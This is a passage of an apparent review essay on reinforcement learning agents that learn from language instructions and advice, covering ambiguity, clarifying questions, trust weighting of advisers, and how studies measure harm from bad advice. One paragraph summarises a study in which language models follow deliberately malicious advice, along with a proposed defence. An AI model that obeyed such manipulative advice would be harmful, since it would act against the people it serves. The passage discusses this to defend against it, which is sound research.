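Here δ is the smallest gap between the average values of two tasks, and d is the smallest gap between their distributions, measured by how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The C's are constants. The distributions of two tasks always differ by at least as much as their averages. If one task always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 0, their averages differ by only 0.05 but their distributions differ by 0.5. With equal constants, the second formula then gives a hundredth as many samples.

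The proof assumes that total rewards are bounded and that a nearly optimal policy collected the data. Xie and colleagues conclude that learning distributions takes fewer samples when there are many tasks, but this doesn't quite follow. Both formulas give a sufficient number of samples, which may be more than necessary, and the proof doesn't establish which constant is larger. The number of tasks also enters both formulas in the same way, so having many tasks doesn't give either method an advantage.

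The advantage also disappears if every total is 0 or 1, because the average then determines the whole distribution. The method needs rewards that vary more, such as those in the grid experiment, which shrank with every step. The agent also still picks the action with the highest average, so it would do no better than chance with the two balls.

The other part of the method aligns behaviour with text by training the vectors of a recorded attempt and its sentence to be similar, much as CLIP does with a picture and its caption. The agent doesn't receive this similarity as a reward, so it can't accumulate reward by staying where the similarity is high.

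For the main test, Xie and colleagues used 125,000 recorded attempts at BabyAI tasks, including 25,000 random ones, which don't meet the theorem's assumption. The table gives success rates on tasks not in the training data. CQL is a standard method for learning from a fixed record, and GCBC imitates the recorded actions.

| Task | GCBC | CQL | DAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 94.4% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
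| Go to an object | 90.3% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| Pick up an object | 78.4% | 71.9% | 87.6% |
| Put one object next to another | 27.4% | 27.6% | 49.1% |
| All | 74.1% | 72.6% | 81.7% |

The gain was largest for sentences that name two objects, which leave the most room for confusion. Adding only the alignment to CQL raised the overall rate to 77.3%, while adding only the distributions raised it to 75.1%, so the alignment helped slightly more, although it has no theorem behind it.

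ALFRED is a simulated household with instructions written by people, such as to go to the other side of a couch. On its validation set, DAIL succeeded in 56.8% of attempts, compared with 50.4% for CQL and 52.0% for the best competing method. Each figure averages three runs that differed by two or three points, so this gain is less certain than the one in BabyAI.

### Filling the gap from a demonstration

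No method can work out which ball the speaker wants without further information. A demonstration can supply it. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The user guides the arm once and says "Stay away", without naming what to stay away from. The method then has three steps:

1. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration curves around the laptop, the model completes the sentence to "Stay away from the laptop".
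2. A language model marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for the completed sentence. Here these would be the positions of the arm's hand and the laptop.
3. A network learns a reward function from the demonstrations. Training penalises it if its output changes when the program adds noise to an unmarked number.

The penalty allows for mistakes in the second step. When Hwang and colleagues instead deleted the unmarked numbers, the network couldn't recover information that the language model had wrongly left unmarked, and it performed worse.

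They tested six simple preferences, staying close to or away from each of the three objects. Each ambiguous instruction left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The language model's suggestions included the right completion 76.4% of the time. The next table shows how well the numbers the model then marked matched the relevant ones. Precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked, and F1 combines the two.

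| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Completed by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Completing the sentences recovered about half of the F1 lost to ambiguity. Recall fell slightly, probably because a vague sentence leads the model to mark nearly everything, including the object that matters, while a wrong completion leaves that object out.

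On preferences it hadn't trained on, the full method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than a standard method trained on the ambiguous sentences. That comparison combines the effects of completing the sentences and marking the numbers, and it uses the most accurate of five rounds of completions, so a typical round would probably help less. Each preference also involved only one object. A path that avoids both the laptop and the person would fit two completions of "Stay away", and the model would have to return both.

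### What the choice of words reveals

A listener can also learn from the adviser's choice of what to say. In the mushroom study by Sumers and colleagues, a guide can name a mushroom ("take this one") or describe a feature ("red ones are good"). Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so a named kind grows in only a third of all possible patches. In the rest, a listener who takes the words literally has to choose at random.

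The guide in their model wants the listener to earn as much as possible over H patches, of which only the current one is visible:

usefulness = (1/H) × reward here + (1 − 1/H) × average reward elsewhere

When H is 1, only the visible patch counts. When H is 4, unseen patches get three quarters of the weight, so a description is usually better, even if the feature it describes is absent from the visible patch.

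The listener can reverse this reasoning:

P(rewards | advice) ∝ P(advice | rewards, patch, H) × P(rewards)

Suppose a spotted red mushroom is growing beside a plain red one, and the guide says to take the spotted one. Taken literally, the advice applies only to spotted red mushrooms. But the two differ only in their spots, so a listener who asks why the guide preferred one can infer that spots are good, and use this in patches without red mushrooms. A listener who doesn't know H can get a clue from the form of the advice. A guide who names a mushroom is probably thinking of the current patch, while one who describes a feature is probably thinking further ahead.

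Sumers and colleagues had 99 people advise imaginary tourists by choosing from menus of mushrooms and descriptions. Nearly all of them sometimes named a mushroom and sometimes described a feature. They mostly named a mushroom when the tourist was visiting one patch and described a feature when there were more to come. The researchers then gave the 2,772 pieces of advice to simulated listeners, which then learned from their own choices. Regret is the reward a listener missed by not always making the best choice.

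| Listener | Average reward in new patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Infers H from the advice | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |

The literal meaning of the advice accounts for about three quarters of the drop in regret, and reasoning about the speaker accounts for the rest. Reasoning helped mainly when the advice named a mushroom, since such advice leaves more unsaid. Listeners with wrong assumptions about H did worse than those with correct ones, but still better than the literal listener.

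The guides knew the true values, and the menus ruled out vague wording. In the model, each colour and pattern also adds a fixed amount to a mushroom's value, so a true description never has exceptions. If plain red mushrooms were poisonous and spotted red ones delicious, this listener couldn't represent the difference and would keep applying "red ones are good" too widely.

### Corrections during an episode

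A speaker who sees the agent misunderstand an instruction can correct it immediately. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained a simulated robot arm to respond to such corrections with two or three objects on a table. If the arm is told to "grasp the cube" and touches the wrong one, a program adds "actually, the green". The agent receives the original sentence and the correction together, because the correction alone omits the action and the shape of the target.

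Besides ambiguity, Röder and Eppe list two other causes of misunderstanding. The agent may not know a word or may mistake an apple for a tomato, and the speaker may name the wrong object by accident. In all three cases the arm ends up at the wrong object, so the program treats them in much the same way.

Only half of the episodes required a correction, so an agent that ignored corrections could still succeed half of the time. In the 2022 study, the agent needed millions of steps to do better than that when pushing one of three objects. In Röder's later experiments, the same kind of agent didn't get above 50% even on the easier task of reaching for an object. A new version that did get above 50% used several value networks and randomly switched off parts of them, so that their estimates varied more when the agent was unsure. The variation dropped sharply about ten steps into an episode, when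 the correction usually arrived.

Röder attributes the improvement to this representation of uncertainty. But the new version also rescaled the signals inside the networks, which often makes training more stable, and the experiment didn't test the two changes separately. Success rates stayed at about 20% for grasping and just over 10% for lifting, which are hard for the arm however the task is worded.

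Invented corrections helped more. After the arm had touched a wrong object, another network wrote an instruction and a correction that matched what the arm had done, and the agent learned from the episode as if it had succeeded. On the pushing task this raised success from about 40% to nearly 100%. Corrections such as "not the red one" were generally harder to learn from, because with three objects they still leave two possible targets.

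These agents received unusually close supervision from a program that had access to the position of every object, detected every wrong touch, and selected objects so that one correction was usually enough to identify the target. Touching the wrong object also did no damage. A correction would come too late to prevent damage in an environment where the first mistake breaks something.

### When a question is worth asking

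An agent can avoid that first mistake by asking. Suppose its best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L more than a right one, and a question costs c. If the answer is always correct, asking pays when

(1 − p) × L > c

In the two-ball example, p is 0.5 and L is 1, so a question is worth up to 0.5. If the speaker wants the red ball 95% of the time, a question is worth at most 0.05. If the agent can go back for the other ball by a detour that reduces its reward by 0.2, L falls to 0.2 and, with p still at 0.5, a question is worth at most 0.1. Asking is therefore most useful when the readings are about equally likely and a wrong choice is hard to undo.

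How much a question helps also depends on whether the meaning stays the same. If the speaker always means the red ball, the agent will learn this from a few rewards, so asking prevents only the early mistakes. Past rewards don't help when the meaning changes from episode to episode, and the agent may need to ask every time.

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests that second situation. A simulated household robot has to bring "the cup" from a home with several cups, and it can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size or location. New scenes have unfamiliar layouts or objects, and new tasks also need more questions than the training tasks.

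| Robot | Success in new scenes | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a matching object at random, then moves it with a perfect planner | 37.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained without questions | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Trained with questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |

When trained without questions, the agent did no better than guessing, as expected, since nothing in the scene reveals which cup the user wants. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of what the answers contribute.

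The robot asked about 2.6 times as many questions as necessary in the new scenes, partly because of how it was rewarded. It earned 10 points for success and lost only 0.05 for each question beyond the allowed number, so an extra question increased its expected reward if it raised the chance of success by more than about half a percentage point. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed more questions without a penalty, the success rate rose further. A user who dislikes interruptions would set a larger penalty and accept that the robot would choose the wrong cup more often.

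When the robot was rewarded only for completing the task, it asked no questions and never succeeded. With added rewards for steps such as picking up the right cup, it asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary but succeeded in only 34.9% of the new scenes. Its success rate reached 89.8% only when it also earned a reward for each question that narrowed the choice. A language model that knew the right object had identified those questions in advance, which is practical in a simulator but harder in a real home.

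The simulated user also had complete information about the scene. A real user may misremember where the cup is or misunderstand the question. With two balls and a user whose answers are right 80% of the time, asking raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, so the question is worth at most 0.3, instead of the 0.5 it would be worth if the user were always right.

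## Deciding how far to trust an adviser

An agent can calculate what a question is worth if it knows that the adviser is right 80% of the time. Usually it doesn't know this, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the advice:

P(a) = w × P_adviser(a) + (1 − w) × P_agent(a)

With the weight w at 1, the agent obeys every suggestion, and with w at 0 it ignores them all.

If the accuracy of both the agent and the adviser were known and only the next reward mattered, mixing their choices would have no benefit. The agent would follow the 80% adviser until its own choices were right more than 80% of the time. Weights between full trust and none are useful because neither accuracy is known and the agent has to make some choices of its own to improve.

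Obeying every instruction can work when a competent person is watching. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo (2024) had 12 people teach a small robot to fetch a cube. When someone said "Now try to go up!", a language model turned the sentence into an action, which the robot took next. The robot succeeded far more often than when the same people could only press "correct" or "wrong". The teachers could see the whole table and correct a mistake one step later, which the author of a manual cannot do.

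Without such a teacher, an agent usually sets the weight in one of four ways.

| What sets the weight | Errors it limits | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule that fades | All errors late in training | All errors early in training |
| The adviser's own uncertainty | Mistakes the adviser is unsure about | Confident errors |
| The adviser's track record | Frequent errors, including confident ones | The first errors, and rare ones in particular situations |
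| Agreement among advisers | Errors that only one adviser makes | Errors that most advisers share |

### A weight that fades on schedule

In the simplest method, the agent follows advice closely at first and less as training goes on. For example, the algorithm in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) starts with the combined policy of several teachers and gradually switches to one that the agent computes from its own experience.

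How well the schedule works depends on whether it fits the adviser. Suppose an agent's own choices are right 25% of the time at the start of training and 95% at the end, improving steadily whatever advice it gets. If its adviser is right 90% of the time, the agent should follow the advice for about the first 93% of training and its own choices after that. Its moves would then be right 90% of the time on average. If the weight on advice instead falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, its moves are right only 81% of the time, because it starts relying on its own choices too soon. If the adviser is right 10% of the time, the same schedule gives 41%, compared with 60% for an agent that never uses advice.

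Advice seems to matter most early in training. When Shihab and colleagues extended one of their tasks to 500 episodes, the advised agent was ahead of the unadvised one at episodes 60 and 120. By the end, its lead had shrunk to 0.016, within the margin of error.

Another option is to give advice a constant weight below 1. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) tested advice that was right 80% to 95% of the time and found that even a small share of bad advice could slow learning considerably. Lowering the learner's "obedience", its chance of following a suggestion, limited the damage. But a learner with low obedience is as likely to ignore a good suggestion as a bad one.

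### Influence that is meant to fade by itself

In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) want advice to lose its influence once the agent no longer needs it. Their program keeps a memory of subgoals and partial routes. A language model supplies the first entries, and the program then adds the agent's own successful attempts and removes entries it rarely uses. The program consults the language model again only after the memory has failed to help for several episodes in a row.

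The memory affects learning through the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected:

Ã = A + ξU

Here A is the ordinary advantage and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. The utility U is high when the agent's move resembles a stored route that earned a high reward and served the same goal. Early in training, when reward is sparse, A is close to zero almost everywhere, so most of the agent's guidance comes from U.

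Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that U becomes negligible as A becomes more reliable, but the formula doesn't ensure this. Suppose one action earns 1 and another, which the memory recommends, earns 0.8. The better action's advantage is 0.2 higher. If ξU is 0.5 for the recommended action and 0 for the other, the recommended action's total is 0.3 higher, and more training only strengthens the preference for it. The memory's influence fades only if ξ or U falls. U may well fall as the agent's own successes enter the memory, but the paper doesn't prove that it will.

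The agent learned faster than the alternatives on FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, though the others eventually caught up. In DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to get through a door, it stayed ahead of ordinary PPO and earned nearly twice the reward of a method that learns subtasks from a language model. On new maps it succeeded in 95.3% of attempts, close to the 97.0% achieved by a method that needs a language model throughout training. Neither experiment used deliberately wrong memories, so the claim about outgrowing bad advice remains untested.

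### Weighting by the adviser's uncertainty

A schedule gives every suggestion the same weight at a given time, although an adviser may know one situation well and another badly. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, let the weight change with each suggestion:

P(a) = (1 − H) × P_LLM(a) + H × P_agent(a)

H is the entropy of the language model's action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose H is scaled to equal 1 when the probabilities are spread evenly over five actions. If the model gives one action a probability of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, H is 0.14 and the advice gets a weight of 0.86. If it gives one action 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, H is 0.76 and the weight drops to 0.24.

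This works only if the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Language models are often overconfident, so Shoaeinaeini and Harrison tried to calibrate theirs, that is, to make its confidence match its accuracy. They ran it several times on each situation, switching off a random 10% of its units each time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. If the runs disagree, the averaged probabilities are more even and H rises.

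The adviser was BERT, an early and fairly small language model. The researchers trained it further on 21,500 situations for which a program had supplied the best action, and it then chose the right action in 90% of cases. The task was to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a reward for each step. An area under the learning curve of 4,319 over 3,040 episodes means an average reward of about 1.4 per episode, since the area isn't scaled to run from 0 to 1.

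| Agent | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|
| Calibrated advice, weighted by entropy | 4,319 |
| Uncalibrated advice | 4,240 |
| Calibrated advice, weight fading in a straight line | 2,978 |
| No guidance | 938 |

Uncalibrated advice achieved 98% of the total gain over no guidance, so most of the benefit came from having an adviser that was right nine times out of ten. Calibration added about 2%. All runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear whether a difference that small would appear again.

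The poor result for fading is harder to interpret. That agent received less and less help, while the entropy-weighted agents kept their adviser to the end. Their scores measure how well agent and adviser did together, and those agents may have learned little by themselves. Either a test without the adviser or a comparison with BERT playing alone would have settled this.

An uncertainty check misses errors that the model makes with confidence. When the calibrated model was wrong, its uncertainty was above 50% in 80% of cases, compared with 76% without calibration. If 10% of its suggestions were wrong, about one suggestion in 50 would be both wrong and confident. In one example, the uncalibrated model's suggestion was to walk into a wall, and its uncertainty was only 23%. The study doesn't report how often uncertainty was also above 50% when the model was right, and a model whose uncertainty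 was always above 50% would score 100% on this test.

With this formula, the agent also cannot overrule a confident error. If the model assigns a wrong action a probability of 0.96, the agent takes that action at least 83% of the time, however often the action has failed before. If the agent instead multiplies the model's probabilities by its own, as in policy shaping, its own evidence can eventually outweigh the advice.

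The calibrated method did slightly worse on a smaller grid, with an area of 4,194, even though 93% of BERT's suggestions there were correct. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute this partly to greater overconfidence on the easier map, where only 75% of the wrong suggestions came with high uncertainty.

### Opinions that include "I don't know"

A probability of 0.5 can mean that an adviser has good evidence for even odds or has no idea. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by writing advice as three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. To turn an opinion into a probability, they divide the uncertain part according to a base rate, which is 1 divided by the number of actions:

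probability = b + u / (number of actions)

With four moves and u at 0.8, an adviser can push this probability no lower than 0.2 and no higher than 0.4.

In their version of the frozen lake, advisers rate squares from −2 for a hole to +2 for the goal, and the program combines each rating with the agent's initial policy. For a rating of −2, the probability p of stepping onto the square becomes

p′ = p × u / (1 − p × (1 − u))

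If p is 0.25 and u is 0.5, p′ is 0.14 before the program rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1. A less certain warning, with u at 0.83, lowers the probability only to 0.22. If u is 0, p′ is 0, so even a false warning rules the square out.

People find it hard to put a number on their uncertainty, so Dagenais and David suggest calculating it, for example from the distance between the adviser and the square. This assumes that people make more mistakes about distant things. That is plausible on a lake, but less so in a game where the nearest object is also the strangest.

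They tested the method on a lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of them holes. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) repeats the test in a different software framework. Each success earned 1 point, so each figure is the number of successes in 10,000 episodes, averaged over 30 runs.

| Uncertainty | Person rating 10% of squares, 2024 | Person rating 10% of squares, 2025 | Program rating holes and goal, 2025 |
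|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,908 | 9,768 | 9,915 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 8,538 | 8,949 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 6,121 | 5,216 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 3,489 | 2,178 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 1,126 | 524 |
| No advice | 607 | 698 | 698 |

A few good ratings helped a lot, but in the 2025 study the benefit was no longer statistically significant once uncertainty reached 0.6. In one case, the advised agent did worse than the one without advice.

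However, these advisers knew the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty themselves. Raising u therefore only weakened correct advice, which reduced the number of successes. The experiments show that uncertain advice has less influence, as intended, but not that uncertainty protects an agent from errors. Showing that would require advisers who make mistakes and are less certain when they do.

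### Learning how reliable an adviser is

An agent can catch a confident error by comparing advice with what happens. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, do this for trainers who label actions "right" or "wrong". Policy shaping needs to know the share of a trainer's labels that are correct, C, and their agent estimates it during training:

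C = (P₁ × h⁺ + P₀ × h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels on an action, P₁ is the probability that the action is the best one, and P₀ is the probability that it isn't. If a trainer has given eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones to an action that is best with probability 0.1, C is (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2) / 10, or 0.26. P₁ depends on the agent's experience and on C itself, so the program repeats the calculation until the values converge, then averages C over the situations the agent meets.

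If an agent estimates a trainer's accuracy at below 0.5, it treats "right" from that trainer as evidence against an action. In a small version of Pac-Man with simulated trainers, one who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. With eight trainers whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%, all the estimates approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without advice. Agents that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate performed badly when the true accuracy was far from 80%.

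A consistently wrong adviser is as useful as a consistently right one only when there are two possible answers. With four directions, the agent can rule out the one the adviser names, but this raises its chance of guessing the best direction only from 25% to 33%.

The estimate also requires something to compare the labels with. If there are only two actions and the agent has received no reward yet, it cannot tell a trainer who is always right from one who is always wrong. An agent facing a sparse reward starts without this evidence, when it depends on advice most. In the task with ten moves in a row, advice that was wrong at every step would keep the agent from reaching the only reward that could show that the advice was wrong.

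A single average hides errors in particular places. An adviser who is right everywhere except at one important fork will have an excellent record when the agent reaches the fork. Yamagata and colleagues suggest a separate estimate for each group of situations, though each estimate would then rest on fewer labels. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent requests labels only for the actions it is least sure about. In preliminary results, this sped up learning in most tasks, including a simulation of blood sugar control. However, the agent is also least able to check the labels for these actions.

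An agent with a long record of an adviser's answers is slow to notice a change in the adviser's accuracy. Suppose the agent starts from one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, then counts 80 right answers in 100. If the adviser then becomes wrong every time, the agent's estimate of the adviser's accuracy takes another 60 answers to fall to 50%. Yamagata and colleagues therefore give old evidence slightly less weight at every update.

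### Checking advice in 2026

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) applies the idea to language models that consult other models. It keeps a reliability estimate for each adviser and one for the model itself, so it can compare them directly, and it updates them whenever it can verify an answer. As the advice in the tests became more misleading, the model relied more on its own reasoning and its performance held up. The method depends on verified answers, which a robot or a player in the middle of a long game may not get.

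Advisers can also mislead on purpose. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that language models followed malicious advice even in environments where they could judge the suggested actions well enough on their own. The paper proposes keeping the adviser's arguments from the model that acts. One call to a language model extracts the suggested action, and a separate call estimates the value of the state that action would lead to. The program also updates an estimate of the adviser's intentions after every action. The separate value estimate can catch a persuasive lie even from an adviser with a perfect record, but only if the model can predict the action's result and judge its value, which is hard in an environment it has never seen.

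Shihab and colleagues check each suggestion against the agent's learned values. The agent follows it only if

lowest plausible value of the suggested action ≥ highest plausible value of any action − ε

where ε is a tolerance. In their test, the check accepted about 47% of corrupted suggestions and 65% of correct ones. If half of all suggestions are corrupted, 42% of those that pass are still corrupted. Agents without the check earned slightly more on both tasks, because it also blocked a third of the good advice. Early in training, an agent knows so little about its actions that it has no firm basis for rejecting anything.

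### Several advisers

Agreement is strong evidence when advisers make their mistakes independently. If three such advisers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and all give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If all three copied the answer from one wiki, the probability is still 80%. Shihab and colleagues note that repeated calls to one language model tend to reproduce the same error, so asking it three times is closer to consulting three advisers who copied from the same wiki.

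Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested what happens when some advisers are consistently wrong. Their experts compare pairs of attempts instead of suggesting actions, and the agent has no other source of reward. It learns a reward R for each attempt and a trust value α for each expert:

P(expert prefers attempt 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

If attempt 1 is better by 1 point, an expert with α = 2 prefers it 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −2 prefers it 12% of the time. A negative α lets the agent learn from an expert who always prefers the worse attempt, whereas other methods would discard that expert's answers or be misled by them.

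The weakness is that reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the experts' answers fit equally well if the honest and dishonest experts are swapped. The method starts by weighting all experts equally, so the majority determines which interpretation it adopts. When most experts were reliable, it chose the right one about 99% of the time in simulations, and on four simulated robot tasks it led to better policies than methods that treat all experts alike. With a dishonest majority, the agent would learn to do the opposite of what people wanted. The agent in Yamagata and colleagues' study doesn't need a reliable majority, because it can use the game's rewards to detect even a single trainer who is always wrong.

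Agents can also advise each other. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents learn side by side and recommend actions to one another. In a group with an expert and a novice that never learned, the others came to follow the expert and ignore the novice. On four simulated movement tasks, agents learning in groups did clearly better than agents learning alone, but only slightly better than agents given random advice. Choosing the right adviser may therefore explain only a small part of the gain.

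An agent can favour the wrong adviser if it ranks advisers badly. In one experiment in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), the agent consults the teacher whose past advice has earned the most total reward, and it came to prefer low-reward teachers. Ranking by total may be part of the reason. A teacher who has earned 0.2 on each of 100 occasions ranks above one who has earned 1 on each of ten. The agent then keeps consulting the first teacher, so the better one cannot catch up.

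### What a theorem can guarantee

In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) prove how much an agent can gain or lose from predicted Q-values given as advice. The agent receives one number for each action in each state at each step of an episode.

Their main condition, which they call distillation, is that in every state the predicted value of the best action must be at least as high as its true value. (A looser version allows small errors.) Wrong predictions for other actions do harm only if they make a worse action look at least as good as the best one really is. These worse actions, along with any best actions that the predictions overrate, form the "fooling set" F.

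Without predictions, regret (the reward missed by not always acting best) grows roughly with √(S × A × T) for S states, A actions and T steps. If the predictions meet the condition, it grows roughly with √(|F| × T) instead, where |F| is the size of the fooling set. Ignoring episode length, if four of 400 state-action pairs are in the fooling set, the limit on regret is a tenth of what it is without predictions.

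The condition treats the two kinds of error differently because the agent soon tests an overrated action, but may avoid the best action if it is underrated.

Golowich and Moitra use an example to show why they need the condition. In a single state, the best action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn slightly less. If the predictions rate every action at the lower value, they are wrong only about the best action, but they don't help at all because they don't show which action is best. If they are instead wrong only about one of the other actions, the agent needs to check little more than that one.

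The agent can't know in advance whether its predictions meet the condition, so the algorithm protects it in case they don't. The version for a single state works as follows:

1. For a share λ of all steps, the agent explores in the ordinary way and ignores the predictions.
2. It keeps a range of plausible values for each action. If a prediction lies outside the range, the agent moves it to the nearest end.
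3. After the exploration phase, it takes the action with the highest corrected prediction.

With many states, errors can build up from one step to the next, so the full algorithm needs more elaborate corrections and ends the exploration phase separately for each state.

Regret grows no faster than √(S × A × T / λ) when the predictions are arbitrarily bad, and no faster than √(λ × S × A × T) + √(|F| × T) when they are good. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 cuts the exploration term, √(λ × S × A × T), to a tenth, but makes the limit for bad predictions ten times as high. Even then, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as training continues, whereas an agent that always followed bad predictions would keep losing at the same rate.

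The guarantee is far too loose to use as a forecast. These formulas leave out large factors for the length of an episode, which Golowich and Moitra didn't try to minimise. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps per episode and λ at 0.01, the full limit for bad predictions drops below the largest possible loss only after about 400 trillion steps. Shihab and colleagues had a similar problem in practice, because the version of their method with a proven guarantee needed such a wide safety margin that it never consulted the adviser. It scored exactly the same as an agent with no adviser.

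## How studies measure harm from bad advice

The theorems are too loose to predict how much bad advice will harm an agent, so researchers have to measure the harm by giving agents bad advice and recording what happens. The measured harm depends on where the errors come from and which other agents the researchers train for comparison.

### Where the errors come from

Some advice is wrong by accident, like the faulty messages players wrote in the study by Colas and colleagues. Such messages show which mistakes people make and how often. They are weaker evidence of how any one mistake affects a reader, because a player who misunderstood the green blocks may also have explained the goal badly. Kadkol and Wong had the same difficulty with a language model's advice. A researcher can avoid this problem by changing a single claim in a correct message and comparing the two versions.

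Random replacement, which Kadkol and Wong used on their sub-skills, lets researchers choose which part of the advice fails. They can then measure what the agent loses without that part, but not the effect of misleading advice.

Researchers can show this with consistently wrong advice, such as the adversarial advice for Mario or the advice to visit every nail. The harm depends on which error the researcher picks. The most hostile advice isn't always the most harmful, since the Mario agent took longer to abandon mediocre advice than adversarial advice. A test with one adversarial message therefore doesn't show the most harm that bad advice can do.

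Simulating reward errors, as Huang and colleagues did with partial-match rewards, gives researchers the most control. But it doesn't show how often real reward models make the same errors.

### What to compare a misled agent with

Suppose four groups of agents train for the same number of steps, each group with a different text, and then attempt the task without any text. The figures are invented.

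| Text during training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | 55% |
| Correct advice | 80% |
| Wrong advice | 45% |

Compared with no advice, wrong advice lowers performance by 15 points. Irrelevant text lowers it by 5, perhaps because the agent has to learn to disregard it, which leaves 10 points for what the wrong advice said. A study with only the last two rows would report a loss of 35 points, because it would also count the 20 points that correct advice adds over no advice.

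The irrelevant text used as a control has to match the advice in more than length. If a program turns the advice into rewards, the irrelevant text should produce rewards of the same size and frequency. If the advice proposes actions, the control group should get the same number of random proposals. The control for a false warning about green blocks could be a warning about an object that never appears.

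Studies often lack one of these groups. Fang and colleagues, for example, tested corrupted mathematics hints but had no comparable model trained without hints. *Peer Learning* did include random advice. Without that comparison, the whole gain from learning in a group would have seemed to come from good advice.

The agents without advice also need to explore well enough to find rewards. If they score 0, even terrible advice can't make an agent score lower. Kadkol and Wong's agent without advice scored near zero throughout, so their experiment could show that damaged advice helped but not that it hurt.

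A weak baseline can make harmful rewards look helpful. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with both a novelty bonus and partial-match rewards had a 73.3% success rate, compared with 0% for plain PPO and 100% for agents with the novelty bonus alone. Only the comparison with the novelty bonus alone isolates the effect of the partial-match rewards, which lowered the success rate.

### Different harm, same area

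Suppose three agents play ten episodes each, with scores between 0 and 1. The first gets no advice and improves steadily. The second gets false advice that delays it, but it then recovers completely. The third gets advice that leads it to a mediocre strategy, and it never finds a better one.

| Agent | Scores over ten episodes | Area under the curve | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
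| Delayed | 0 five times, then 1 five times | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stuck | 0.5 every time | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The delayed agent was behind the unaided one for the first five episodes, and the stuck agent was behind for the last five, but measuring area alone shows no effect from either piece of advice. If the experiment continued, only the stuck agent would keep doing worse than the unaided one.

The same ambiguity affects real results. Huang and colleagues calculated the area as

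area = wins during training / episodes of training

and ended a run once the agent had won 1,500 times. A run that ends this way with an area of 0.55 lasted about 2,727 episodes. The agent may have won 55% of them from beginning to end, or lost the first 1,227 and won all the rest.

Reporting the success rate as well as the area helps separate runs that never reached the goal from runs that reached it but did worse. The rates fit 30 runs (three rooms with ten random seeds each), so 73.3% would mean that 22 runs reached the goal and eight never did. If those eight had an area of 0, the other 22 averaged 0.25, which gives the reported 0.183 overall. The false rewards therefore seem to have stopped about a quarter of the runs from reaching the goal and cut the area of the rest to less than half of the 0.55 reached with the novelty bonus alone. This is a rough estimate, since the failures may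 have been concentrated in the harder rooms.

Four further measures would show most of what the area hides.

- **Final performance.** This is the average score late in training, ideally with the advice removed. The choice of moment matters. The returns of Kadkol and Wong's agents collapsed and partly recovered after the agents had copied damaged advice, so tests at 0.2, 0.8 and 2 million steps would give three different verdicts. With random moves for both picking up the key and finding the box, the return was only about 0.2 at 2 million steps, and the agents were still improving in general when training ended.
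- **Time to recover.** This is the number of episodes before the misled agent draws level with the unaided one and stays there. An average over only the runs that recover is too optimistic. If six runs out of ten recover after four episodes and the other four still haven't after 20, the average of four episodes describes only the lucky six. It is better to report the share of runs that have recovered by each episode.
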